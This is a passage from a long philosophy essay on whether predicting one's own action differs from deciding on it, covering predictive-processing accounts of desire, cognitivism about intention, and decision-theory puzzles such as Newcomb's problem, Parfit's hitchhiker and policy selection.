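*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) argues that a single state cannot both register that your hand is hanging at your side and be your wish to have it round a mug. If the brain gives the prediction enough weight to drive the movement, it must give less weight to the evidence about where the hand is. Yet people can watch their hand as they reach and adjust when something knocks it off course. The paper also discusses addiction, in which people can feel a strong compulsion to take a drug that they don't expect to enjoy.

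Colin Klein raises a different problem, which Junker and colleagues take up. Suppose you drink because you predict, "When I am thirsty, I drink water." The prediction has to withstand contrary evidence, or a long thirsty afternoon would lead you to drop it instead of finding a tap. But if you learn that the water is contaminated, you need to drop the prediction at once. You could add an exception for contaminated water, then another for salt water, and so on indefinitely, but it is much simpler to say that you no longer want the water.

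Sajid and colleagues modelled an agent that learns its preferences the same way it learns its beliefs, by counting what it observes. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, notices that it has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and begins to favour spaghetti. Soon it eats nothing else and concludes that it likes spaghetti. In simulations by Sajid and colleagues, an agent that ran into obstacles more often than it reached its goal learned to seek out the obstacles. An agent that learns its preferences this way resembles the one Yudkowsky described, except that its own past behaviour takes the place of the stranger.

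### Whether active inference shows that predictions produce action

If Adams and colleagues are right about the spinal cord, some of the states that neuroscientists call predictions move the body, and movement does not always need a separate command. Some of the theory's supporters also apply it beyond signals in the spinal cord. *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* describes the process as starting from our belief that we will make a goal-directed movement.

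But a prediction, in the sense that matters for the walker, is a belief that someone holds on evidence that it is likely to be true. Just before you reach for the pencil, your senses indicate that your arm is still, and your brain has to discount that evidence for you to move. When the prediction doesn't match the arm's position, the arm moves to match the prediction. That makes the prediction more like the shopper's list than the detective's. *Reflections on agranular architecture*, which defends the theory, says these signals serve as "motor intentions".

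Increasingly, the theory's defenders also separate moving from choosing. *The phantastic organ* (Friston and Parr, 2026) distinguishes "mere active inference", in which reflexes fulfil whatever the brain predicts, from the kind people use, which selects among courses of action by their expected consequences. *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, 2022) draws a similar line between motor control and decisions. Yudkowsky thinks the brain reuses some of its predictive machinery to send control signals, but that predicting and planning are still very different.

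Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues that the contrast between belief and desire is unnecessary, because desire is itself a form of inference. Andy Clark, a philosopher who helped to popularise the predictive view of the brain, also treats desires as predictions. If they are right, the animal leaves the dark room because it keeps expecting a full stomach even while hungry, not because of a separate desire. But it has that expectation because a full stomach is good for it. An animal that predicted the state of its stomach from the evidence alone would expect to stay hungry, and it could make that prediction come true by staying where it was.

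## A speaker whose statement of what she will do makes itself true

A host asks a guest at a party how long she can stay. "I will leave at six," she says. She hasn't promised anything, and nobody would mind if she stayed for supper. But because she said it, she expects to leave at six, and at six she fetches her coat because she expected to leave then, just as she would have left at seven if she had said seven.

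The speaker's statement sounds like a forecast, and it comes true, but it also seems to be the point at which she made up her mind. Some philosophers think it is both a prediction and a decision, because they hold that deciding to do something is forming a belief that you will do it. This view, called cognitivism about intention, is the most serious challenge to the idea that predicting your own action is different from deciding on it.

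David Velleman developed a well-known version of this idea in the 1980s. His paper "Epistemic Freedom" (1989) starts from the fact that statements like the guest's don't carry the usual risk of error. If two statements can't both be true, you normally risk being wrong by asserting either, but the guest knows that whether she says "six" or "seven", she will turn out to be right. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom, the freedom to affirm any of several incompatible propositions "without risk of being wrong" (Fernandes 2016, *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*).

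Velleman thinks we can have this freedom even when we have conclusive evidence about what will happen. He adapts an example from Anscombe in which a doctor says where a nurse will take a patient, and the nurse follows what he says. Suppose all the doctor's evidence shows that the patient will end up in the operating theatre. Part of that evidence concerns what the doctor himself is about to say. If he said "X-ray" instead, the nurse would take the patient there. So the doctor could contradict what his evidence proves and still be right.

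This is also Velleman's explanation of why we feel free. In his lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Holton quotes Velleman's distinction between two ways the future might be open. It is causally open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature do not fix what will happen, and epistemically open if they do not fix how we must describe it to be correct. Velleman thinks that when we deliberate, we have epistemic openness and mistake it for causal openness.

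### Why she does what she said she would

A statement about what someone will do can make itself true only if something gets her to act on it. The nurse acts because of the doctor's authority, and the guest, according to Velleman, acts because she wants to know what she is doing. In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he explains that an agent satisfies this desire mainly by first knowing what he is about to do. Someone who walks into a kitchen and forgets why has lost this knowledge, and tends to stop until she remembers.

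*Velleman's spandrel* describes Velleman's account of why everyone would have this desire. A curious creature wants to understand what goes on around it. If it is also self-aware, it realises that its own behaviour is part of what goes on, so it wants to understand that too. Velleman thinks the human will is an accidental by-product of curiosity and self-awareness.

The desire need not be strong, or even conscious. Let us put some invented numbers on it. Suppose the guest's wish to leave has a strength of 5 and her wish to stay has a strength of 6, and her desire to do what she expects adds 2 to whichever option she expects to take. If she expects to leave, leaving wins by 7 to 6. If she expects to stay, staying wins by 8 to 5. More generally, if *a* is her wish to leave, *b* is her wish to stay and *k* is her desire to do what she expects, either expectation will come true as long as

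|a − b| < k.

When the gap is larger than *k*, what she expects makes no difference. If the party is dreadful, she will leave whatever she expects. This implies that people cannot decide on an act they are already very strongly motivated to do, which is awkward because most of us would have thought those decisions were easy. Fernandes notes that Velleman accepts this result.

Velleman also doesn't count every self-fulfilling belief as a decision. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of an insomniac who believes that he will not fall asleep. The belief keeps him awake, and he knows it does, but he does not intend to stay awake. Velleman therefore adds that the belief must come from a desire for it to be true, and that the person must understand the belief as self-fulfilling. The first condition rules out the agent that shot itself because a stranger said it would.

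### Knowing what you are doing without looking

Velleman's theory might also explain what Anscombe called knowledge without observation. If someone asks why you are standing on a chair, you can answer, without watching yourself to find out, that you are changing a light bulb. Anscombe thought that acting intentionally requires this kind of knowledge. A man who saws a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith is not intentionally sawing Smith's plank, though he may be intentionally sawing a plank.

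This knowledge is less mysterious if an intention is a belief about what you are doing. The guest already believed that she would leave, and that belief led her to the coat rack. She did not infer that she was leaving from seeing herself put on her coat.

Kieran Setiya keeps the link between intention and belief but explains the motivation differently. According to the blog post *setiya on intentional action* (2009), he weakens Anscombe's requirement, so that someone who acts intentionally must believe that she is doing the act but need not know it. If she has a reason, she must also believe that she is acting for that reason. For example, the guest might believe that she is leaving because the last train goes at half past six. Setiya thinks this attitude is also "desire-like", because it motivates her to leave.

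So Setiya does not need a general desire for self-knowledge to explain how an expectation leads to an act. But the beliefs in his account help motivate action, as desires do, and a critic may wonder why we should call them beliefs. The same question came up when designers of active inference agents called an agent's preferences its beliefs.

### The case for saying that intending is believing

Marušić and Schwenkler offer a simpler argument. They imagine that a friend who wants to share a hotel room asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding. Although the question is about the future, Daniel answers it by considering whether he would enjoy the wedding, what it would cost and whether he has an obligation to go, rather than by working out how often he goes to weddings.

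If Daniel's decision to go and his belief that he will go were separate, he would have to infer "I will go" from "I have decided to go", presumably using evidence about how reliably he carries out his decisions. People don't usually seem to make this inference. Marušić and Schwenkler's explanation is that there is no inference to make, because the intention Daniel has once he decides to go is his belief that he will go.

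They also draw on the fact that the same sentence can express either an intention or a belief. Hedging works similarly for both, since "I intend to go" usually sounds less definite than "I will go", much as "I believe it's raining" sounds less definite than "It's raining." Davidson suggested instead that when you tell someone you will do something, your saying so, and not your intention, may imply that you believe it. Marušić and Schwenkler ask how anyone could then express an intention rather than a belief. Hauthaler (2023), in *Strong cognitivist weaknesses*, argues that their account fails to explain several aspects of how people express intentions.

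Their argument from planning is probably better. If Petra intends to be in Paris in February, she should arrange to meet friends there and not in New York. Wanting to be in Paris, however badly, would not commit her to this. It is hard to see why she should book a bike tour to Versailles if she regards it as an open question whether she will be in France.

Marušić and Schwenkler grant that other theories can explain all of this, and claim only that theirs does so most simply. *Intention as Belief* (2021) goes further and proposes that, in the fundamental case, intending to do something, believing you are going to do it and being about to do it are the same thing.

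### Whether the guest is only wishing

Any such view has to answer an objection that Paul Grice raised in 1971. Before the guest spoke, she had no evidence that she would leave at six rather than seven. She would have had evidence once she believed it, but she could not use that evidence to form the belief. Believing something because you want it to be true, before you have evidence for it, looks like wishful thinking.

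Velleman replies that the guest runs no risk of being wrong. As soon as she has the belief, she has good evidence for it, because she knows it is self-fulfilling. Fernandes thinks this confuses being justified in *holding* a belief with being justified in *forming* it. She adapts an example from Rae Langton, in which a boy called Carlo wonders what Santa will bring him. In previous years he has always received whatever he came to expect, because his mother found out what it was and bought it. He therefore has good evidence that any reasonable belief about his present will come true. But he has no evidence that he will get a toy bear in particular, and isn't entitled to conclude that he will. Fernandes thinks this remains true even after he finds out about his mother.

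Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, agrees that accuracy gives a person no reason to believe one thing over another when she would be right either way, as with the agent choosing between A and B in the last section. But he thinks she can have what he calls an optimistic reason, which shows that it would be good if the belief were true. He distinguishes this from a reason that shows it would be good to have the belief. Suppose a millionaire will pay the guest to believe that she will leave at six. The money is a reason of the second kind, and Antill does not think it can justify the belief. The last train is an optimistic reason. It is not evidence that she will leave at six, but since her leaving depends on what she believes, she can use it to settle what will happen.

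Antill's account seems to imply that Carlo, once he understands the arrangement, may believe he will get whichever present would be best. This sounds like wishful thinking if we picture him guessing what is in the parcel, but much more sensible if we say he is choosing his present and his mother will buy what he chooses. In that case, though, he has decided on a toy bear rather than worked out from the evidence that he will get one.

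In *Intention as Faith*, Langton (2004) compares intentions to the confidence of William James's imagined climber, who is stuck in the Alps and can escape only by a terrible leap. He has never tried anything like it and has no evidence that he can do it. He will jump well and survive if he is confident, but if he doubts himself he will hesitate until he is exhausted and then fall. His desire to get across enables him to believe that he will, and the belief enables him to get across. If every intention were like this, even intending to leave a party would require a little faith.

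Fernandes adds that a person may be unable to form a belief even if it would be self-fulfilling. She imagines Raamy, who stubbornly does whatever he expects to do. If he believed he would swim into a river full of crocodiles, he would swim. But he is too afraid of crocodiles to form that belief, and he knows this, so he does not feel free to choose to swim. Velleman can therefore explain why the guest feels free to leave at six or at seven only if she feels able to form either belief. That looks much like the freedom to decide that he set out to explain.

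Marušić and Schwenkler avoid some of these problems by denying that intentions are leaps of faith. Their theory does not cover beliefs that come true merely because someone holds them. The climber's confidence helps him by steadying his feet, whereas the guest is committed to making her belief true. If she can't find her coat at six, she looks for it. She also needs to see something worthwhile in leaving, not just in believing that she will.

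This is a good reply to Langton, but Velleman can't use it, since he does identify intentions with self-fulfilling beliefs. Marušić and Schwenkler's answer to Grice is more doubtful. They say that when something is up to you, evidence about whether you will do it must be inconclusive, so you can't be at fault for not relying on it. But the host may have watched the guest leave fifty parties at exactly six. A better reply is that such evidence, however good, doesn't show whether leaving is worth doing. Setiya looks for the missing justification in practical skill. On his account, someone who knows how to do a thing can be entitled to believe, without first collecting evidence, that she will do it.

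### People who intend what they doubt they will do

Like the forgetful man who means to post his bills, Michael Bratman intends to stop at a bookstore on his way home but knows he is likely to cycle straight past it without thinking. Davidson has a better example. A man presses hard as he writes on a page, intending to make ten legible carbon copies. He isn't confident that he is succeeding, because the lowest sheets may be too faint to read. But if all ten copies are legible, he has made them intentionally.

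Davidson's example is a problem for Anscombe too. The man in it cannot know without observation that he is making ten copies, since he has to lift the sheets and look. Frey (2023) lists Davidson and Keith Donnellan as early critics of the requirement that people know what they are intentionally doing.

One response is that the copier only intends to *try* to make ten copies, and he can easily believe that he will try. Archer defends this response in *Trying Cognitivism* against John Brunero, who thinks it seriously weakens cognitivism because cognitivists can then no longer use the link between intention and belief to explain what they wanted it to explain. The response also doesn't fit the copier's behaviour very well. If he finds nine good copies and a smudge, he has tried, but he hasn't done what he set out to do.

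Marušić and Schwenkler prefer to say that people who doubt they will do what they intend have only a partial intention, which is also a partial belief. Sometimes the person has not fully made up her mind. Annie intends to go to a party but may end up watching Netflix, so both her intention and her belief are weak. In other cases the intention has an unstated condition. Petra may be unsure that she will fly to Paris because airline workers might strike. She intends to fly if there is no strike, and she fully believes that she will fly in that case.

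They treat the bookstore the same way. Bratman intends to stop there provided he doesn't lapse into autopilot. A basketball player taking a free throw intends to score provided he doesn't shoot it wrongly.

This works well for Annie and Petra. It is less convincing for the basketball player, because "I will score unless I shoot it wrongly" is close to "I will score unless I miss", which every spectator also believes.

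The copier is harder still. Suppose he is 90% confident that each sheet will be legible, and suppose that the sheets succeed or fail independently. The chance that all ten will be legible is then

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

The copier can expect each sheet to be legible and still expect to fail at making ten, yet he intends to make all ten. Marušić and Schwenkler say that their weak beliefs are not credences, so they might object to the numbers. But a man who would bet against himself at even odds does not seem to believe, even weakly, that he will succeed. A cognitivist could reply that the copier must believe *something* about what he is doing, for example that he is pressing hard. He does believe that, but it is a different belief from the belief that he will make ten copies, so his intention to make ten is still not a belief that he will.

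Marušić and Schwenkler have an argument against Bratman in return. Bratman thinks that rational people's intentions and beliefs must fit together into a consistent picture of the future. But you can rationally imagine rain while believing that the day is sunny, because imagining something does not commit you to its truth. They argue that if intentions have to be consistent with beliefs, that must be because intentions do commit you to the truth of something. Bratman instead traces the demand for consistency to the practical advantages of governing your own life, and it is hard to carry out a plan that conflicts with what you believe will happen.

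### Two kinds of belief about your own future

Suppose the host had told the guest, "You'll leave at six. You always do." She believes him, and because she likes to do what she expects, she leaves at six. Her belief was self-fulfilling even though it came from evidence. Fernandes uses a case like this to argue that Velleman's epistemic freedom is not special to decisions, since the guest could also have been right if she had believed she would stay. To distinguish this belief from a decision, a cognitivist has to consider how she arrived at it.

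Marušić and Schwenkler accept this. On their view, Petra believes that she will fly to Paris and that her flight will contribute to global warming. Both beliefs are about what she will do, and she may form them at the same moment. But only the first is an intention, because it rests on her seeing the trip as worthwhile, while the second rests on her evidence about what flying does.

The two kinds of belief also call for different responses to contrary evidence. If the host learns that the guest nearly always stays late at parties, he should become less confident that she will leave at six. The guest can respond to the same evidence by setting an alarm or asking a friend to leave with her. She may also decide that leaving isn't worth the trouble, but then she has changed her mind about what to do, not just revised her estimate of what she will do. Marušić has written separately about people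 who resolve to do something they have evidence is difficult, such as giving up smoking.

Marušić and Schwenkler allow that someone could regard their theory as a verbal variant of Bratman's, but they say this is because Bratman's own view is more cognitivist than he admits. They note that Hieronymi has distinguished intentions both from ordinary predictions and from predictions based on practical reasons. They see no need for three categories, because they think a prediction based on practical reasons is already an intention.

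But they do not think anyone can form an intention by estimating how likely she is to act. The guest may be right to call her decision a belief that she will leave at six, but she still has to arrive at it by thinking about the last train, supper, or how much she is enjoying the party.

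## An agent with reasons to conceal its name

Whether a woman tells a stranger her name can matter far more than whether the guest left the party at six or at seven. Suppose people have asked for her name 200 times, and she gave her real one 198 times. Tonight a man at a bus stop asks, and something about him makes her wonder whether he is the person who has been following her home.

Going by her record, she can be 99% confident that she will tell him her name. A friend betting on what she will do could use that estimate. But she is deciding whether to tell him, and having given her name to 198 receptionists, neighbours and new colleagues is no reason to give it to this man.

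### Working out whether to tell him

Suppose that telling a stalker her name would cost her 50 units of utility. Concealing it from a harmless person would cost her 1, because it is awkward and she might have made a friend. The other two outcomes cost nothing. If q is the chance that the man is a stalker, the expected costs are:

telling: 50q

concealing: 1 − q

She should conceal her name when 50q is greater than 1 − q, that is, when q is greater than 1/51, or just under 2%.

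So she does not have to think he is probably a stalker. If she puts the chance at one in ten, telling him her name has an expected loss of 5, and concealing it has an expected loss of 0.9. As with the umbrella, the threshold depends only on how bad each mistake would be. Her record is not part of the calculation, so she would get the same threshold if she had told only 20 people out of 200.

An agent that acted on its forecast would ignore all this. It might do whatever it thought it was most likely to do, in which case it would tell the man, at an expected cost of 5. Or it might match its odds and tell him with probability 0.99, which is hardly better:

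(0.99 × 5) + (0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 4.96

Either way, the agent would behave the same if it were certain he was the stalker. Telling him would bring its record to 199 out of 201 and make it very slightly more confident that it would tell the next person.

The agent could make a more careful forecast. Perhaps the woman's two refusals both came on nights when a man frightened her. Her record for such nights is then two refusals out of two, and acting on it would keep her safe tonight, but only because she decided well on those nights. If she had blurted out her name both times, the same method would lead her to do it again.

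Her record may still be useful to her. Someone who knows that she nearly always gives her real name will probably believe a false one, which is a reason to invent a name instead of refusing to give one. In that case she is using the record to predict what the other person will believe rather than what she will do.

### A forecast that covers every situation

A much better forecast would list every situation s in which someone might ask for her name and give P(a | s), the probability of each act a, such as telling them, in that situation. A policy that assigns probabilities to acts has the same mathematical form, and every number in the two could be the same. A critic could fairly ask why a decision procedure is anything more than a detailed enough forecast.

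The woman's choice of odds and a forecast of her behaviour can have the same numbers, just as the shopper's list can match the detective's, but changing the stakes could distinguish them. Suppose she learns that her stalker has become violent, so that telling him her name would be worth −500. If she is choosing her odds by what the acts are worth, she now has a reason to conceal her name whenever the chance of a stalker is above 1/501. Someone forecasting her behaviour has a reason to change the odds only if he expects her to respond to the news.

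A good forecaster would expect that and change his table to match hers. But he can do this only because she is weighing the danger for herself. If she were waiting to see his table before she did anything, she would have no response to the danger for him to predict.

The two tables also need different corrections, as the two lists did. Say she has concealed her name from 19 of the 20 men who frightened her, and a forecaster puts the probability that she will do so again at 95%. The next time, she is tired and tells the man. The forecaster should lower his figure to 19 out of 21, or about 90%. If her policy was to conceal her name, she has no reason to change it, but she should be more careful when she is tired.

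Finally, she acts on her policy, while the forecaster can keep his table to himself. If she found the table and began to act on it, it would become her policy, in effect to do what she has usually done. That can be sensible for someone who has chosen well in the past and has no time to think, but because of those earlier choices.

Even a perfect forecast of how people win can make a poor policy. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. The best policy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player does next, and every other sequence loses.

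Now suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and we build an agent that does whatever the model predicts a winning player would do. One player in eight plays three diamonds and wins. Half the players start with a heart and half of those win, which is a quarter of all players. Only a third of the winners therefore started with a diamond, so the agent starts with a diamond only a third of the time. It wins two thirds of its games:

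(1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

The model's predictions are exactly right for the players it learned from. Most of those who started with a diamond went on to lose, so the agent tends to avoid starting with one. But when it does start with a diamond, it always plays two more and wins.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on the agent's own games fixes this. In the card game, the agent's chance of starting with a diamond goes

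1/3 → 1/2 → 2/3 → 4/5

and on towards 1. But at every round the agent copies only the games that it won. If it had copied all its games, winning or not, it would have gone on playing exactly as before.

### Refusing when she has nothing to hide

So far the woman has treated each request for her name separately. That may not be enough if other people know her habits.

Suppose she needs to hide on one day in ten. If she refuses to give her name only on those days, a refusal gives her away, because anyone who hears about it can infer that she is hiding. Now suppose she also refuses on half of the other days. She then refuses on

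0.1 + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.55

of all days, and the chance that she is hiding when she refuses is

0.1 / 0.55 ≈ 0.18.

She loses an average of 0.45 a day to awkwardness this way. If her stalker acts only when he is more than half sure that she is hiding, she can reduce this to 0.1 by refusing on one in nine of the harmless days, so that half her refusals come on days when she has nothing to hide. If she loses 50 whenever a refusal gives her away, she would lose an average of 5 a day by refusing only when she needs to hide.

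But on any particular harmless day, refusing looks like a mistake, because she loses 1 and has nothing to hide. If people learn her habits by watching her, today's refusal also affects how they will interpret later ones, which may make even a single refusal worthwhile. This benefit disappears with someone who already knows how she makes decisions. Nothing she does today will change his mind about her, so she has no reason to refuse unless she is hiding, and he knows this.

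In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study situations like this, where outcomes depend on an agent's policy as well as its actions. They imagine testing a self-driving car by randomly choosing whether it drives carefully or aggressively each day. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, and the car probably does better on its careful days. But if a company sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn that they can cut in front of these cars. The cars will then take longer to get anywhere and lose some of the safety they were supposed to gain.

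They also show that the best policy is sometimes a random one, using an old story about Death. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who can predict your policy, goes wherever he expects to find you. Let surviving be worth 10 and dying 0. If you stay with probability p, your expected utility is

20p(1 − p).

This is 0 if you are sure to stay or sure to flee, and 5 if you toss a fair coin. Death knows that you will toss the coin but not how it will land. For the same reason, the woman should choose at random which harmless days to refuse on. If she refused every Tuesday, her stalker could ignore Tuesdays.

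### Choosing the act or choosing the policy

You can choose the best act for the situation you are in, or you can compare whole policies, choose the best one, and do whatever it assigns to your situation. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, say these methods often agree, because the best policy is usually to do whatever is best given what you have observed. When the methods disagree, Soares and Fallenstein think you do better by choosing the policy.

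In the example, an artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher who can predict the agent's behaviour from its code has written a virus that would cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. If he releases it, the agent has a day to stop it by paying $100 million. He is cautious and will release it only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

If the virus is already out, paying loses $100 million and refusing loses $150 million, so it is better to pay. But a policy of paying attracts the blackmail. An agent whose policy is to refuse loses nothing, because the researcher never releases the virus.

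This example helps to separate a modest claim about policies from a strong one. The modest, familiar claim is that a decision procedure must select acts by their merits, given the agent's information. An agent meets this requirement if it pays to save $50 million or refuses because refusing discourages blackmail, but not if it pays because it has usually paid. The strong claim is that you should follow the best policy even when another act would now be better.

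The woman needs only the modest claim to decide what to do at the bus stop, but she may need the strong claim to justify refusing on a harmless day when her stalker already knows how she thinks.

### Newcomb's problem

In 1969, Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to the best-known test of the strong claim. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday someone who is right about such choices 99% of the time predicted what you would do. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that one, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

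In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett quotes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is a psychologist who has tested 200 people. Half of them took the extra thousand and half turned it down, and he was wrong about only one. He may have based his predictions on their genes, their childhoods or their answers to ink-blot tests.

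Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how good the news would be that you had done it. If you take one box, it probably contains the million, so you can expect

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

If you take both, you can expect only

$1,000 + (0.01 × $1,000,000) = $11,000.

Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it causes, and nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box. Let p be the chance that it is full. Taking only the opaque box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

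Someone else makes the forecast here, and it matters only because money depends on it. Neither side recommends taking one box on the grounds that you are likely to do so.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend the strong claim. They think you should ask which output of your decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, not which physical act would. The predictor has in effect worked through your procedure in advance. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. If both work properly, they will display the same answer, although neither affects the other. You should therefore compare taking only the opaque box when it is almost certainly full with taking both boxes when it is almost certainly empty, rather than holding the prediction fixed.

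Yudkowsky and Soares don't think you should treat every correlation this way. Suppose a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theorists seem committed to avoiding cigarettes, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares say you should smoke, because whether you have the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of your decision. Even a causal decision theorist would treat the two cases differently if she could commit early enough. She would commit to taking one box before the predictor made a prediction, but she would see no point in committing not to smoke.

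The usual reply is that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people, and that you could just as well invent a predictor who pays people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor in Newcomb's problem cares only about what she expects you to do, not how you decide, and that anyone can take one box.

An agent that learns by trial and error may not find its way to the best policy. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, let p be the probability that the agent takes one box, which the predictor knows. The average reward for each act is

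one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5.

Whatever p is, the agent earns 5 more by taking both boxes. A learner that estimates the value of each act and increasingly favours the better one can therefore settle only on taking both, which earns it 5. However, the agent's average reward is 5 + 5p, so it would earn 10 if it always took one box.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to town if she will pay him when they get there. She has no money with her, and he will have no way to make her pay later, but he is very good at telling whether people will pay.

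Say that the rescue is worth 1,000,000 to her, the fare costs 1,000, and the driver is right 99% of the time. A hitchhiker who would pay on arrival can expect

0.99 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = 989,010.

An agent who would not pay can expect 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. But by the time she has to pay, she is already safe in town, and paying gets her nothing.

A sincere promise may not save her. She can want very much to pay while she is in the desert, but if she knows she always does whatever is best for her at the time, she can predict that she will keep the money, and so can the driver. Hieronymi points out that confidence in your future resolve may be a crucial part of your reason for starting on a course such as whistle-blowing, but the hitchhiker has no such confidence to offer.

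Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory does better here than causal or evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist would keep the money. An evidential one would too, because once she is in town she already knows that the driver has rescued her, and paying would give her no further evidence of it.

Barnett proposes a compromise that keeps causal reasoning but uses it to choose policies. An agent that reasons this way sometimes ignores what it has observed, such as the fact that it is already in town. Barnett admits that this is counterintuitive but thinks it becomes a virtue when an agent has to give people reliable assurances.

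### What causal decision theorists say against it

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed a version of the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks the strong claim has absurd consequences. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. You are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. Functional decision theorists say you should refuse to pay, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it.

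Schwarz also questions whether people who follow the best policy do better. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and you can see the million. You will leave with $1,000 more if you take both boxes than if you take only the million. People who would take both rarely see the million, and Schwarz agrees that this matters to an engineer deciding what sort of agent to build. But the best sort to build depends on the agent's surroundings. If someone were punishing functional decision theorists, the engineer should build a different sort of agent.

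This seems right, but it leaves the hitchhiker in the desert. Schwarz would change what an agent cares about and leave its decision rule alone. A proud man who would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer has a good reason to refuse. A hitchhiker who minds breaking her word more than losing the fare will pay when she gets to town, and the driver can see that she will. The woman who needs to hide could come to enjoy being mysterious, and then she would lose nothing by refusing on harmless days. Schwarz admits that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but thinks that people practically never meet predictors like the one it describes.

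Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that ordinary statistical patterns in people's behaviour might make a predictor accurate enough for the evidential calculation to favour one box. With these sums of money, the predictor needs to be right only slightly more than 50.05% of the time. Neal thinks you should clearly take both boxes when the predictor relies on such patterns.

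Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate your thoughts. If that simulation would be conscious, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulated one. If you are the simulated one, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in. Causal decision theory then also recommends taking one box. If Neal is right, Newcomb's problem doesn't support the strong claim, because taking one box is the best policy only when it is also the best act.

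Some philosophers object that you have made your decision before the predictor makes her prediction, and that thinking about it afterwards only reveals what you were going to choose. Neal attributes this view to Wolfgang Spohn and answers that people can reconsider an opinion and come to a quite different one.

Those who accept the strong claim still have to say when an agent should choose its policy. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski suggests that the agent choose one after a little thought, then use what it learns later to carry it out. An agent that chooses too early may know so little that it chooses badly, while one that waits too long will already have learned facts it would have done better to ignore. Demski calls the proposal a "dirty trick" because it includes no principled way to pick the moment, and Martín Soto, commenting on it, thinks there can be no general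 solution. The woman has to know enough about her stalker to see why she should sometimes refuse for no reason, but she has to settle on the policy before she finds out whether she needs to hide today.

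## A chooser who puts odds on her own choice

The driver in the desert and the predictor with the two boxes both put odds on what someone else would do. Suppose instead that a diner who is still choosing between red and white wine says there is a 70% chance that she will have the white. A waiter who has served her for years could sensibly say this, but some philosophers think that she can't, or at least shouldn't, put odds on her own choice until she has made it.

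Levi's slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction came up earlier, with the walker who was certain that she would take a walk. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two theses that people defend under this slogan. The weak thesis is that someone choosing among options does not give any of them a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that she does not give them any probability at all. The diner's 70% is compatible with the weak thesis but not with the strong one. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) lists Spohn and Levi among those who think a chooser cannot have such odds, and Joyce and Hájek among those who think she can.

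Levi applies the thesis only to the choice she is making now. He allows her to put odds on what she will order next Tuesday, just as she might on what anyone else will order.

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, considers someone who says he is very unlikely to wear his shorts outdoors next winter. Spohn takes this remark to be about the circumstances, though it sounds like a probability for an act. The speaker doubts that he will face a choice in which wearing shorts would be best, such as when it is warmer than 20 degrees, someone offers him 1,000 marks to wear them, or fashion suddenly requires them. Spohn thinks the remark is out of place once the speaker has to decide whether to wear them.

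This works for someone who always does what is best in the circumstances. A man who drinks too much at New Year might also think he could go out in shorts even when it is a terrible idea. He is then predicting his own choice as well as the weather, but the choice is a later one, and Levi allows such predictions.

Spohn's main reason for the strong thesis is that the odds the diner puts on her own choice of wine make no difference to what she chooses. She chooses the wine she likes most, given what she expects to follow from drinking it. Since nobody could work out her odds from her choices or her preferences, Spohn sees no sense in saying that she has any.

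### What she would pay for a bet on herself

Spohn and Levi also argue from betting. One way to measure a person's credence in an event is to ask the most she would pay for a ticket that wins a prize if the event happens. If she would pay at most 6 for a ticket worth 10 if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.6. We can ask the diner the same question about tickets on her own order, supposing that red wine is worth 5 to her and white is worth 7, in the same units as the prizes.

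The first ticket pays 10 if she has the red. Without it, she would have the white and get 7. If she buys the ticket for a price c and has the red, she gets

5 + 10 − c,

which is more than 7 as long as c is less than 8. So she would pay up to 8, and buying the ticket would change her order. The other ticket pays 10 if she has the white. If she buys it and has the white, she gets 7 + 10 − c, which is more than 7 as long as c is less than 10. She would pay up to 10.

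If these prices measured her credences, she would have a credence of 0.8 in having the red and 1 in having the white. They add up to 1.8, when they should add up to 1. (Nobody could actually sell her both tickets for 18. If she were offered them together, she would see that only one could win.)

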